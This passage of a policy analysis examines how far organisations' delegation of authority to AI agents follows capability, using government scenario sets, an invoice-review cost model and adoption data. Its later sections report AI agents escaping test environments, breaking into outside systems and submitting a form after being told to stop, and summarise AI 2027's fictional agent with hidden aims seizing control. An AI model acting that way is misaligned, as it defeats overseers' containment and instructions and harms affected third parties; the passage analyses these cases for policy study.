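| **Capability 4–5** | Empty | Empty | Take-Off |
| **Capability 3** | Empty | Empty | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| **Capability 1–2** | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Empty |

In the five scenarios, higher capability goes with higher adoption. Every scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score of at least 4, while the two scenarios with a capability score of 1 score 3 or lower for adoption. Five scenarios cannot fill all nine cells, but the empty cells include both the corner where capable systems go largely unused and the corner where weaker systems are used everywhere.

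The gaps follow from the Government Office for Science's stated assumption that higher capability generally drives higher adoption. The Office acknowledges that barriers could keep capable systems out of use, in which case fewer people might lose their jobs than the systems' capability would suggest. It says less about the opposite case, in which people widely use less capable systems. It expects people to use such systems less, though it allows that this may not always happen and that use would probably remain fairly high.

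The office let adoption vary more independently of security than of capability. It also expects people to adopt AI more readily when the systems are secure, yet the correlation between its security and adoption scores is about −0.04. Take-Off has the lowest possible security score but an adoption score of 4, because governments and companies in an arms race disregard safety concerns. If people in a hurry might adopt insecure systems, they might also adopt mediocre ones, and the set could have included a scenario in which they did.

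Departments that reuse the scenarios are left with the same gaps. The UK health department assumed high capability and selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three feature advanced AI. All three also score 4 or 5 for adoption, so none covers a future in which excellent diagnostic software exists but hospitals barely use it. A health department has good reason to worry about that future, but it would have to write its own scenario to test its plans against it.

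### What one adoption score leaves out

Augmented Growth and Take-Off have the same adoption score, 4, but people play almost opposite roles in them. In Augmented Growth, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, which the Government Office for Science defines as keeping meaningful oversight or decision-making authority. In Take-Off, agents carry out entire projects and do business with other agents. People still sign off strategic decisions, but they almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand. The adoption score doesn't capture this difference in depth of delegation.

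Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are a better pair for studying delegation, because the office describes AI capability in nearly the same words in both but gives the systems different amounts of authority. In Augmented Growth, the law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people in the loop. In Transformation Economy, competition pushes firms to adopt AI quickly and accept the legal risks, and people override their agents less and less. This difference in authority is easy to miss because most of the detail comes under labour displacement and the adoption scores are only one point apart.

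The comparison between Open Frontier and Augmented Growth is less clear. Open Frontier scores 3 for adoption. Businesses' use of AI is uneven across sectors, which matches the bottom of the axis, but those that use it often give it significant access and autonomy, which matches the top. The score looks like a compromise between narrow use and deep delegation. Augmented Growth scores 4, with wider use and explicit limits on what agents may do. On this reading, businesses in Open Frontier delegate more deeply where they use agents, despite the scenario's lower adoption score.

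Other passages complicate that reading. Most cognitive workers in Open Frontier manage several agents, but they check in periodically and don't delegate fully. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, that would make them consultants or approvers rather than observers. The agents in Augmented Growth can complete work that would take an experienced person a month or more, so even with limits they may do a great deal between human decisions. Slow Burn also describes periodic checks in almost the same words, though organisations there often grant agents only limited access and autonomy, so the description does little to distinguish shallow delegation from deep.

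The text supports concluding that businesses in Open Frontier often give their systems more authority than businesses in Slow Burn do, although the systems are about equally capable. The office doesn't specify how often people check on an agent or what it can do between checks, so the text doesn't establish whether businesses in Open Frontier also give their systems more authority than businesses in Augmented Growth do.

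Open Frontier still comes closest in the set to moderately capable systems with wide authority. Its AI outperforms experts at software and cybersecurity but struggles with open-ended tasks and needs people to step in from time to time. Slow Burn has the same capability and shallower delegation, but it is a poor comparison case because the two scenarios also differ on every other axis. Open Frontier has far more freely available models, weaker security, greater job losses and worse international relations. If a policy worked in Slow Burn and failed in Open Frontier, the cause might be agents with too much authority or, equally, criminals using a model that anyone can download.

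### Delegation inside the capability axis

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, used scenarios to explore what agents might do with personal information. Its *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* covers all four combinations of high or low capability with high or low adoption.

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | *Agents in waiting.* Pilots succeed, but cost, distrust and unclear liability prevent wider use. | *Ubiquitous agents.* Reliable agents work across the economy and deal with one another. |
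| **Low capability** | *Scarce, simple agents.* Few organisations trust agents, and those that use them supervise heavily. | *Just good enough to be everywhere.* Faulty agents spread through shops, banks and public services. |

The ICO expects the kind of harm to change with capability. When capability is low, most harm comes from errors and careless use, such as an agent sending personal records to the wrong person. In "agents in waiting", it comes from people misusing agents that work well. In "ubiquitous agents", it comes largely from agents doing what their users intend, such as collecting everything publicly known about a neighbour. Mistakes still happen there, but they are hard to find among so much activity. A regulator that planned only for the diagonal would miss the many complaints about bad agents and the rare, complicated cases of specialists using good ones.

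This grid therefore covers the combinations that the Government Office for Science left out. However, its axes aren't capability and delegation. The ICO counts autonomy as part of capability, along with reliability, alignment, the ability to work across different tasks and several other characteristics. It recognises that these might not improve together, but considers grouping them sufficient for its purposes. Some people it consulted said that what an agent is capable of can depend on the controls and choices of the organisation using it.

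The Government Office for Science treats autonomy as part of adoption, while the ICO treats it as part of capability. Suppose that nearly every company has an agent that makes one mistake in 100,000 invoices, but lets it write only drafts. On the Government Office for Science's axes, capability is high and adoption is somewhere in the middle, because use is wide but autonomy is low. On the ICO's axes, adoption is high and capability is uncertain, because the agent is very reliable but has little autonomy. Neither set has a scenario that clearly matches this future. Even "Agents in waiting" doesn't fit, since it assumes that few organisations use agents.

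The ICO's scenario "Just good enough to be everywhere" mostly describes wide use of agents with shallow delegation. Companies market agents aggressively, users know little about their flaws or decide to ignore them, and agents are used in law, finance and healthcare before they are good enough. This resembles the world of moderately capable systems with wide authority, but the ICO also expects a great need for human oversight, with people authorising tasks one at a time and checking the work frequently. Correcting agents becomes routine, and some supposed agents are really low-paid workers.

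The regulator adds that irresponsible or ill-informed users might skip the checks. In the invoice example, checking every payment takes a clerk 50 hours a month. If every company does this, the main drawback of mediocre agents is the time people spend correcting them, and businesses may doubt the agents were worth buying. If companies skip the checks, each saves the 50 hours but sends out about 30 wrong payments a month. Capability (leaving autonomy aside) and adoption are the same in both cases. A government might respond to the first by helping companies check more cheaply, and to the second by making someone liable for the losses. The ICO puts both cases in one cell of its grid and treats the unchecked one as an exception.

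### The case for leaving delegation out

Every additional axis makes a scenario set harder to build and to read. Six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations and 15 pairs of axes to check for contradictions, and a seventh axis raises these to 128 and 21. The Centre for Future Generations settled on about ten storylines because readers can only take in so many. Officials with an afternoon for a workshop may get through three or four, so a scenario about delegation would have to replace one about, say, war or a financial crash.

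Because capability and delegation tend to rise together, a set with room for only a few scenarios might reasonably concentrate on futures where the two are at similar levels. Delegation is also hard to observe. Surveys count the firms that use AI, but few organisations know how many of their agents' errors they would catch.

These are good reasons for caution, but existing sets don't apply them consistently. In its latest edition, the Government Office for Science took labour displacement out of adoption and gave it its own axis, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. The correlation between the displacement and capability scores is about 0.76, higher than the figure for adoption. The office evidently thought jobs important enough to justify a separate axis despite the overlap. Delegation has at least as strong a claim to its own axis, since how widely people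 use AI also differs from how much authority they give it.

Whether a delegation axis is worth adding depends on the decision the scenarios are meant to inform. Hobbs and colleagues' four scenarios are well suited to an official designing safety tests for new models, who mainly needs to know what those models could do. Deciding how many benefit caseworkers to retain, or who should pay when an agent sends money to the wrong account, requires scenarios in which the same software has different amounts of authority.

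## Why capability alone does not settle how much is delegated

How good an AI agent must be before an organisation delegates work to it depends on what it costs to check the work, who pays for mistakes and how hard the agent is to connect to existing systems. Scenario writers who let delegation follow capability assume that organisations hand work to an agent once it is good enough, but these factors can lead firms to use the same agent in different ways.

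### A rule for one task

Suppose an accounting firm pays invoices on behalf of its clients and is considering an agent for the job. Its expected net gain per invoice, compared with leaving the work to its clerks, is

*w* − *c* − *rv* − *p*(1 − *rk*)*qL*.

Here *w* is the labour saved and *c* is the cost of running the agent. A clerk reviews a share *r* of the invoices, at a cost of *v* each. The agent gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, and a review catches a share *k* of those errors. The firm could measure *k* by planting errors. An error that gets through causes a loss of *L*, of which the firm bears a share *q* and other people bear the rest. Capability affects the result mainly through *p*.

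Each extra review costs *v* and saves *pkqL* on average. If these quantities are fixed, the firm should review either every invoice or none, and it does better without review when

*p* < *v* / (*kqL*).

In an invented example, *w* = £20, *c* = £1, *v* = £5, *k* = 0.8, *L* = £1,000 and the agent errs on 4 per cent of invoices. If the firm must cover every loss, *q* = 1. With full review, the firm saves £20 per invoice, spends £6 on the agent and the clerk, and loses an average of £8 to errors the clerk misses, for a gain of £6. Without review, it would lose an average of £40 per invoice to errors and end up £21 worse off than without the agent.

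A second firm's contract makes its clients bear 90 per cent of any loss. A third firm bears all its losses but must also spend £7 per invoice connecting the agent to old software.

| Firm | Gain with full review | Gain with no review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears every loss | £6 | −£21 | Use the agent and review everything |
| Bears a tenth of losses | £13.20 | £15 | Use the agent and review nothing |
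| Bears every loss, pays £7 for integration | −£1 | −£28 | Leave the work to the clerks |

All three firms use the same agent, with the same error rate. The first would stop reviewing invoices only if the agent erred on fewer than 0.625 per cent of them, or one in 160. The second would stop if the error rate were below 6.25 per cent.

### What the formula leaves out

Few firms review everything or nothing, because invoices differ in value. If a wrong payment loses the full value of the invoice, the first firm should review invoices above about £156 and leave smaller ones unreviewed. For the second firm, the cut-off is about £1,560.

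The firm also has to estimate *p*. It can test the agent on old invoices, but it would need to see the agent handle about 480 in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.625 per cent. Next year's invoices may differ from last year's, especially if fraudsters work out which ones the agent gets wrong.

An average error rate does not distinguish scattered errors from simultaneous ones. At an error rate of 4 per cent, a firm with 1,000 invoices a month expects about 40 errors a month. A faulty update could cause 1,000 errors in one month, followed by two years with none. The average is the same, but a small firm might survive only the steady losses.

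The formula also assumes that the existing clerks make no mistakes, which makes the agent look worse than it is. And it assumes that the person deciding cares about the whole firm's costs. A manager whose budget gets the £20 saving while another department bears the losses will act as if *q* were lower.

### Liability, checking, integration and competition

Contracts, courts, regulators and customers all influence *q*. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts Boeing with companies that emit carbon. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, so Boeing had good reason to care about safety, whereas companies that emit carbon bear little of the damage it does.

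New regulation could lower *q* if complying with it protected companies from lawsuits. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed AI legislation that would avoid this by keeping existing civil liability. A company that failed to take due care would still be liable for the resulting harm, even if it had followed the AI rules.

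The cost of checking varies greatly with the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a computer can verify, with open-ended research, which needs expensive human review. They point out that the cost of monitoring can make a person the cheaper choice for high-consequence work. For the first accounting firm, a person becomes cheaper once a review costs more than £11. When checks become cheaper, some firms that had avoided the agent start using it, and some that had stopped checking start again. The second firm, which bears a tenth of its losses, would resume reviewing if a check cost less than £3.20.

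Integration is largely a fixed cost, so it matters more to small organisations. The £7 per invoice might be £7,000 a month spread over 1,000 invoices. A firm with 10,000 invoices a month would pay 70p per invoice for integration and gain £5.30 on each by using the agent with full review. Only the larger firm would delegate, though both could buy the same software.

Competition can make speed valuable. If clients leave firms that pay bills slowly, using an agent brings in revenue as well as saving labour. In the example, the third firm would use the agent with full review if the extra benefit were just over £1 per invoice, but the first firm would stop reviewing only if it were more than £27. On these figures, competition would lead firms to adopt supervised agents much more easily than it would lead them to stop supervising.

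Competition can still weaken precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Carlsmith considers this possible but not inevitable. He notes that drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet don't seem to be in a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have set a high enough minimum standard.

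### Too little trust and too much

A firm acts on its beliefs about *p* and *k*, and people can misjudge both. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than the alternative. In some of the experiments, participants forecast how well MBA students had performed from their applications, and could tie their pay either to their own forecasts or to those of a more accurate statistical model. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform their own forecasts.

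Aversion like this could stop the first accounting firm from using its agent. If the firm believed the error rate was 8 per cent rather than 4, it would expect to lose £2 per invoice even with full review, and so would turn down a gain of £6. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. An approval step might therefore make staff more comfortable with an agent, even if the step catches few errors.

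*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. How much they trust an algorithm may depend largely on whether they have seen it fail.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers gave correct suggestions for the first ten images, then wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

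If the accounting firm's clerk caught only 20 per cent of the agent's errors, the firm would lose £18 on each invoice while believing that it gained £6. At 46 per cent it would still lose about £8, and the clerk would have to catch 65 per cent for the firm to break even. The mammogram figures are only a rough guide to *k* in an office, because radiologists sometimes erred even when the suggestion was right. Wrong suggestions were also far more common in the experiment than they would be from a good agent, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual. If so, ordinary checking may catch a smaller share of errors.

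Aversion can leave a capable agent unused, and automation bias can give a moderately capable one real authority that nobody meant to grant. Both could easily happen in the same organisation. Its managers might reject agents for years because of a few well-known mistakes, then approve one and find within months that staff had stopped reading its work.

### Agents with different aims

The accounting firm's errors are accidents, but an agent may also pursue something other than what its owner wants. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that whether an owner should delegate to such an agent depends on its accuracy, how closely its aims match the owner's, and its reach, meaning the options available to it.

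In one of their examples, Alice has to decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob knows more because he learns one of the two values that are not in the box. If he decided for her and shared her aims, her average would be 2.33. But half the time he values opening the box 4 more than she does, and half the time 3 less. He therefore sometimes opens the box when he should leave it closed for her sake, or the reverse. Alice's average falls to 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets by deciding for herself. Herrmann and colleagues use a different scoring method but reach the same conclusion.

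Greater reach can make delegation more worthwhile. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, but Alice can choose from only three boxes, while Bob can also open two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice would make 0.67 per decision and Bob 1.9. She would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1.20 for himself each time. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since an agent with more options may have more harmful ones. Access to a company's bank account, for example, lets an agent do more useful work and more damage.

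Herrmann and colleagues also show that the conditions are much stricter when an owner delegates everything. Alice should let Bob make every decision only if, on learning what he believes and wants, she would agree with his ranking of every pair of options. She can tolerate disagreement when she delegates a narrow set of decisions. Suppose Bob says there is a 60 per cent chance of rain whenever rain is certain, and a 40 per cent chance whenever it is certain to stay dry. Alice, who has no idea whether it will rain, would disagree with his probabilities if she heard them. She should still let him decide whether to accept a simple bet on rain, because he never does worse than she would and sometimes does better.

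This analysis assumes that Alice and Bob both consistently maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true of people or AI systems. They describe how people should delegate, so their results are not evidence of what organisations do. The results still show why greater capability does not by itself justify wider authority, since a more capable agent may be more accurate and have greater reach without sharing more of its owner's aims. An owner could discover this by trial and error with invoices, but Herrmann and colleagues caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

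### Whether competition closes the gap

Carlsmith treats building and deploying AI systems as separate steps in his six-premise argument about existential risk. His first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best people at important tasks. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. Later premises concern deployed systems, which he defines as those that have moved from the laboratory to a position of real-world influence. He comes close to describing deepening delegation when he notes that deployment is sometimes a series of decisions, each of which gives a system somewhat more influence.

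Capability alone does not settle how much is delegated, because people can decline to use what they know how to build. Carlsmith argues that if engineers could not stop planes from crashing, people would not fly. But he expects restraint to become harder as capability grows. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine, there would be strong pressure to let them. Others would want the chimpanzees' help to win elections or wars, and anyone who refused it might lose to someone who accepted.

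*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), applies similar reasoning to a race between companies. A fictional American developer uses each generation of agents to help build the next. In 2027 its staff find evidence that the newest agent has aims of its own, but a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company keeps using the agent, whose successors acquire authority across the economy, government and armed forces until people can no longer take it back.

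Competition is a strong reason to expect delegation to track capability. As agents improve, organisations that rely on them move faster, while those that insist on human checks fall behind. Delegation could deepen this way even if nobody wanted it to. Carlsmith describes how the most powerful systems could end up with the least cautious developers because those developers spend less time on safety. If the same applies to organisations that use agents, a few cautious ones would not change the outcome, because they would lose customers or influence to the others.

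But *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the company restricts the suspect agent and moves to systems that people can understand better. The two endings start from the same technology and rivalry, and differ in how much authority the company lets its agent keep. The scenario therefore treats delegation as a choice, though one made under great pressure.

Members of the scenario's team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on track. These results are better evidence about the pace of AI progress than about how people respond to it, because the decisive transfers of authority in the scenario don't happen until 2027.

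Lifland (2026), one of the scenario's writers, thinks governments could ease the pressure. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably cannot do it alone. He recommends pausing AI research and development now, negotiating an international agreement, and resuming only if China seems determined to race regardless.

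### Developers that restricted their own agents

AI developers are a good test of the competition argument, since they face strong rivals and know their systems well. Two leading developers restricted their own agents in 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent found a gap in the network controls during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

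OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not restore the agents' internet access, and it intends to keep that access blocked during training until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company had already cut many connections after July, but agents it assigned to look for weaknesses found them in almost every remaining service.

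Anthropic also halted some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its agents took unauthorised actions online, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In October it restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations after its models exploited flaws in real websites and one submitted a form despite being told to stop before that step. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restrictions will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

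In November, Amodei (2026) announced two more measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News adds that smaller research projects would continue during the delay, and that approved models could work on safety and security during the 14 days.

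The internet restrictions and the 14-day wait are better evidence that delegation can diverge from capability than pausing or delaying training, which slows the growth of capability itself. The restrictions and the wait reduce what agents may do without making them less able to do it. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

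Those release dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article. It points out that outsiders cannot verify the training delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the article accepts that it did postpone something.

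The restrictions fit the decision rule reasonably well. The incidents gave both companies reason to raise their estimates of *p* and *L*, and *q* was already high because a developer is easy to blame when its agent breaks into someone else's systems. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An anonymous buyer of the same technology might not have imposed such restrictions.

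Restraint can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. Both companies restricted their agents for a time despite competition, but they seem to doubt that voluntary restraint would be enough.

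Some users of agents have cut back too. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that several large and mid-sized American banks responded to the Hugging Face incident by limiting their internal agents' running time, credentials and access to critical systems. No bank had suffered a similar incident. All the major American banks still use agents, so they seem to have restricted them without giving them up. One source said the incident had also discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

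### How far the two remain linked

Capability still limits which levels of delegation make sense. The best level for the three accounting firms depends on the agent's error rate as follows.

| Firm | Don't use the agent | Use with full review | Use without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears every loss | Above 7% | 0.625% to 7% | Below 0.625% |
| Bears a tenth of losses | Above 70% | 6.25% to 70% | Below 6.25% |
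| Bears every loss, pays £7 for integration | Above 3.5% | 0.625% to 3.5% | Below 0.625% |

An agent that is wrong 80 per cent of the time is useless to all three firms, and one that errs once in 1,000 invoices could work unreviewed at any of them. Between those extremes, firms can reasonably disagree about how much to delegate, and an agent with a 5 per cent error rate would get a different role at each.

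A scenario that pairs high capability with shallow delegation needs a reason why organisations hold back. If an agent errs once in 100,000 invoices, the risk of mistakes alone doesn't justify spending £5 to review each one. The scenario would need very high integration costs, a law that requires human approval, or managers who distrust the agent more than they should. If a scenario instead gives moderately capable systems wide authority, the explanation could be that other people bear the losses, that reviewers miss most errors, or that speed is worth more than accuracy.

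More errors can also get through when an agent becomes more capable. Suppose the first firm's agent makes errors on 0.7 per cent of invoices. At that rate review is worth its cost, so the firm checks every invoice, and 1.4 wrong payments in every 1,000 still go out. An update then cuts the error rate to 0.6 per cent. Review is no longer worth its cost, so the firm stops. The firm is slightly richer, but wrong payments rise to six in every 1,000, more than four times as many as before.

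In AI research, delegation can also increase capability, because agents that work on their successors may produce better ones sooner. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow this process. It is therefore hard to construct a scenario in which AI developers delegate most of their research to agents but capability stops improving. Delegating invoice payments hardly raises this problem, since it does little to improve the next model.

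## Capable systems adopted slowly in the economy

Capable agents can speed up AI progress by doing AI research, but they could take decades to make much difference in the rest of the economy, as electric motors did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the effects to come slowly even if capability keeps rising fast, so a disappointing new model would not be evidence for their view.

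### From a new method to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. Individuals and teams decide to use the products. Finally, firms reorganise, and laws and social norms change, so that people can get the full benefit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this path with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers also learn from how people use the products, so slow adoption could also hold back invention.

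Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. The last stage is much harder to predict because it often requires many organisations to act together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of the delay, and a more capable language model would not change that.

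In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan also stressed the gap between models and products. Part of the gap is reliability. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to settle a supplier's account, and one wrong step spoils the result. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it settles 82 per cent of accounts correctly. At 95 per cent per step, it settles only 36 per cent correctly. A developer can show that an agent is capable of the task by filming one success, but a company that wants 99 per cent of its accounts settled correctly needs an agent that gets 99.95 per cent of steps right.

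Access to a product doesn't guarantee use either. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, much of it for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

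They describe their thesis as both a prescription and a prediction. They want many of the limits on AI to lie outside the systems, in institutions and the law, where better technical design can't remove them. For the same reason, they doubt that self-improving AI would transform the economy quickly, though they concede they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

### Electricity and tractors

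Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big productivity gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

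Tractors spread slowly too. According to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*, each horse that a tractor replaced freed about three acres that had grown its feed, yet only 4 per cent of American farms had a tractor by 1920. Farm mechanisation eventually raised American GDP by 8 per cent.

Using an agent to draft payments in an office designed for clerks is like using a large electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts. It saves some typing, but the invoices still arrive as scanned letters and need the same signatures. The company would save far more if suppliers sent invoices in a standard format, warehouses confirmed deliveries electronically, and staff dealt only with mismatches. But most of those changes require cooperation from other firms, which a better agent wouldn't secure.

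The comparison has limits. Factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, and they had good reason to wait until the old ones wore out. An office can run an agent on the computers it already has.

### Why AI might spread faster

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how fast AI is spreading. People who expect rapid diffusion often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these were curious early users, that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They accept that instant access has removed one bottleneck and has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

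A better argument for speed is that AI can help with its own integration. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a company's accounts, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides some evidence that this has begun. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. The number of tools grew 36-fold in 13 months. In January 2025, 6 per cent of new servers showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them. By February 2026 the share was 62 per cent, and the true figure was probably higher, because the method detected only help that developers had left visible.

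If agents write these connections cheaply, the accounting firm that faced integration costs of £7 per invoice might soon pay £2 and start using the agent. But part of the £7 might go to retraining staff and renegotiating contracts with clients, and software can reduce those costs much less. Publishing a tool also costs little, so the number of tools available is weak evidence of how many companies use them.

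Some critics accept that economic change will be slow but object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of the *AI 2027* writers to set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in November 2025. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until a much stronger and more general form of it existed, and that this form would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about how soon the stronger form will arrive and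 how much human institutions could slow it down, but a planner looking a few years ahead can use either view to describe an economy in which firms are slow to delegate.

### What firms were doing in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. The question was the same both times, so broader wording does not explain the rise.

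New technologies often spread along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. A logistic curve through these two readings reaches half of firms around the end of 2029 and 90 per cent in late 2035. Two readings are far too few for a forecast. If the July figure had been 21 per cent, the curve wouldn't reach half until early 2031. An increase of four points in eight months is therefore compatible with either a quick spread or a fairly slow one.

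Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. That fits the idea that integration is largely a fixed cost, which a big firm can spread over more work. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit had hardly changed. Profit may lag behind use, or rivals may have passed their savings on to customers.

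Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A bottleneck could explain both figures, since a large improvement in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. If design, review and testing take as long as before, the total time falls by 23 per cent and the team can make 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. However, the 36 per cent is chosen to fit the figures, and developers may also have used AI to make many small changes of little value.

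AI developers report far deeper use within their own companies. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It later estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

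The companies reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 per cent. The share of code that AI writes also measures coding activity more than finished products. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

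Even so, AI developers very probably use agents much more than the average firm. Their staff know the systems well, they can test code by running it, and they don't need a client's permission to change how they work. They show how fast delegation can deepen where barriers are low. A hospital or an insurer faces higher barriers, so its planners can't assume that they are two years behind Anthropic and will follow the same path.

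### How much autonomy users grant

None of these surveys covers what agents may do without a person. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper uses whole working sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by the many agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

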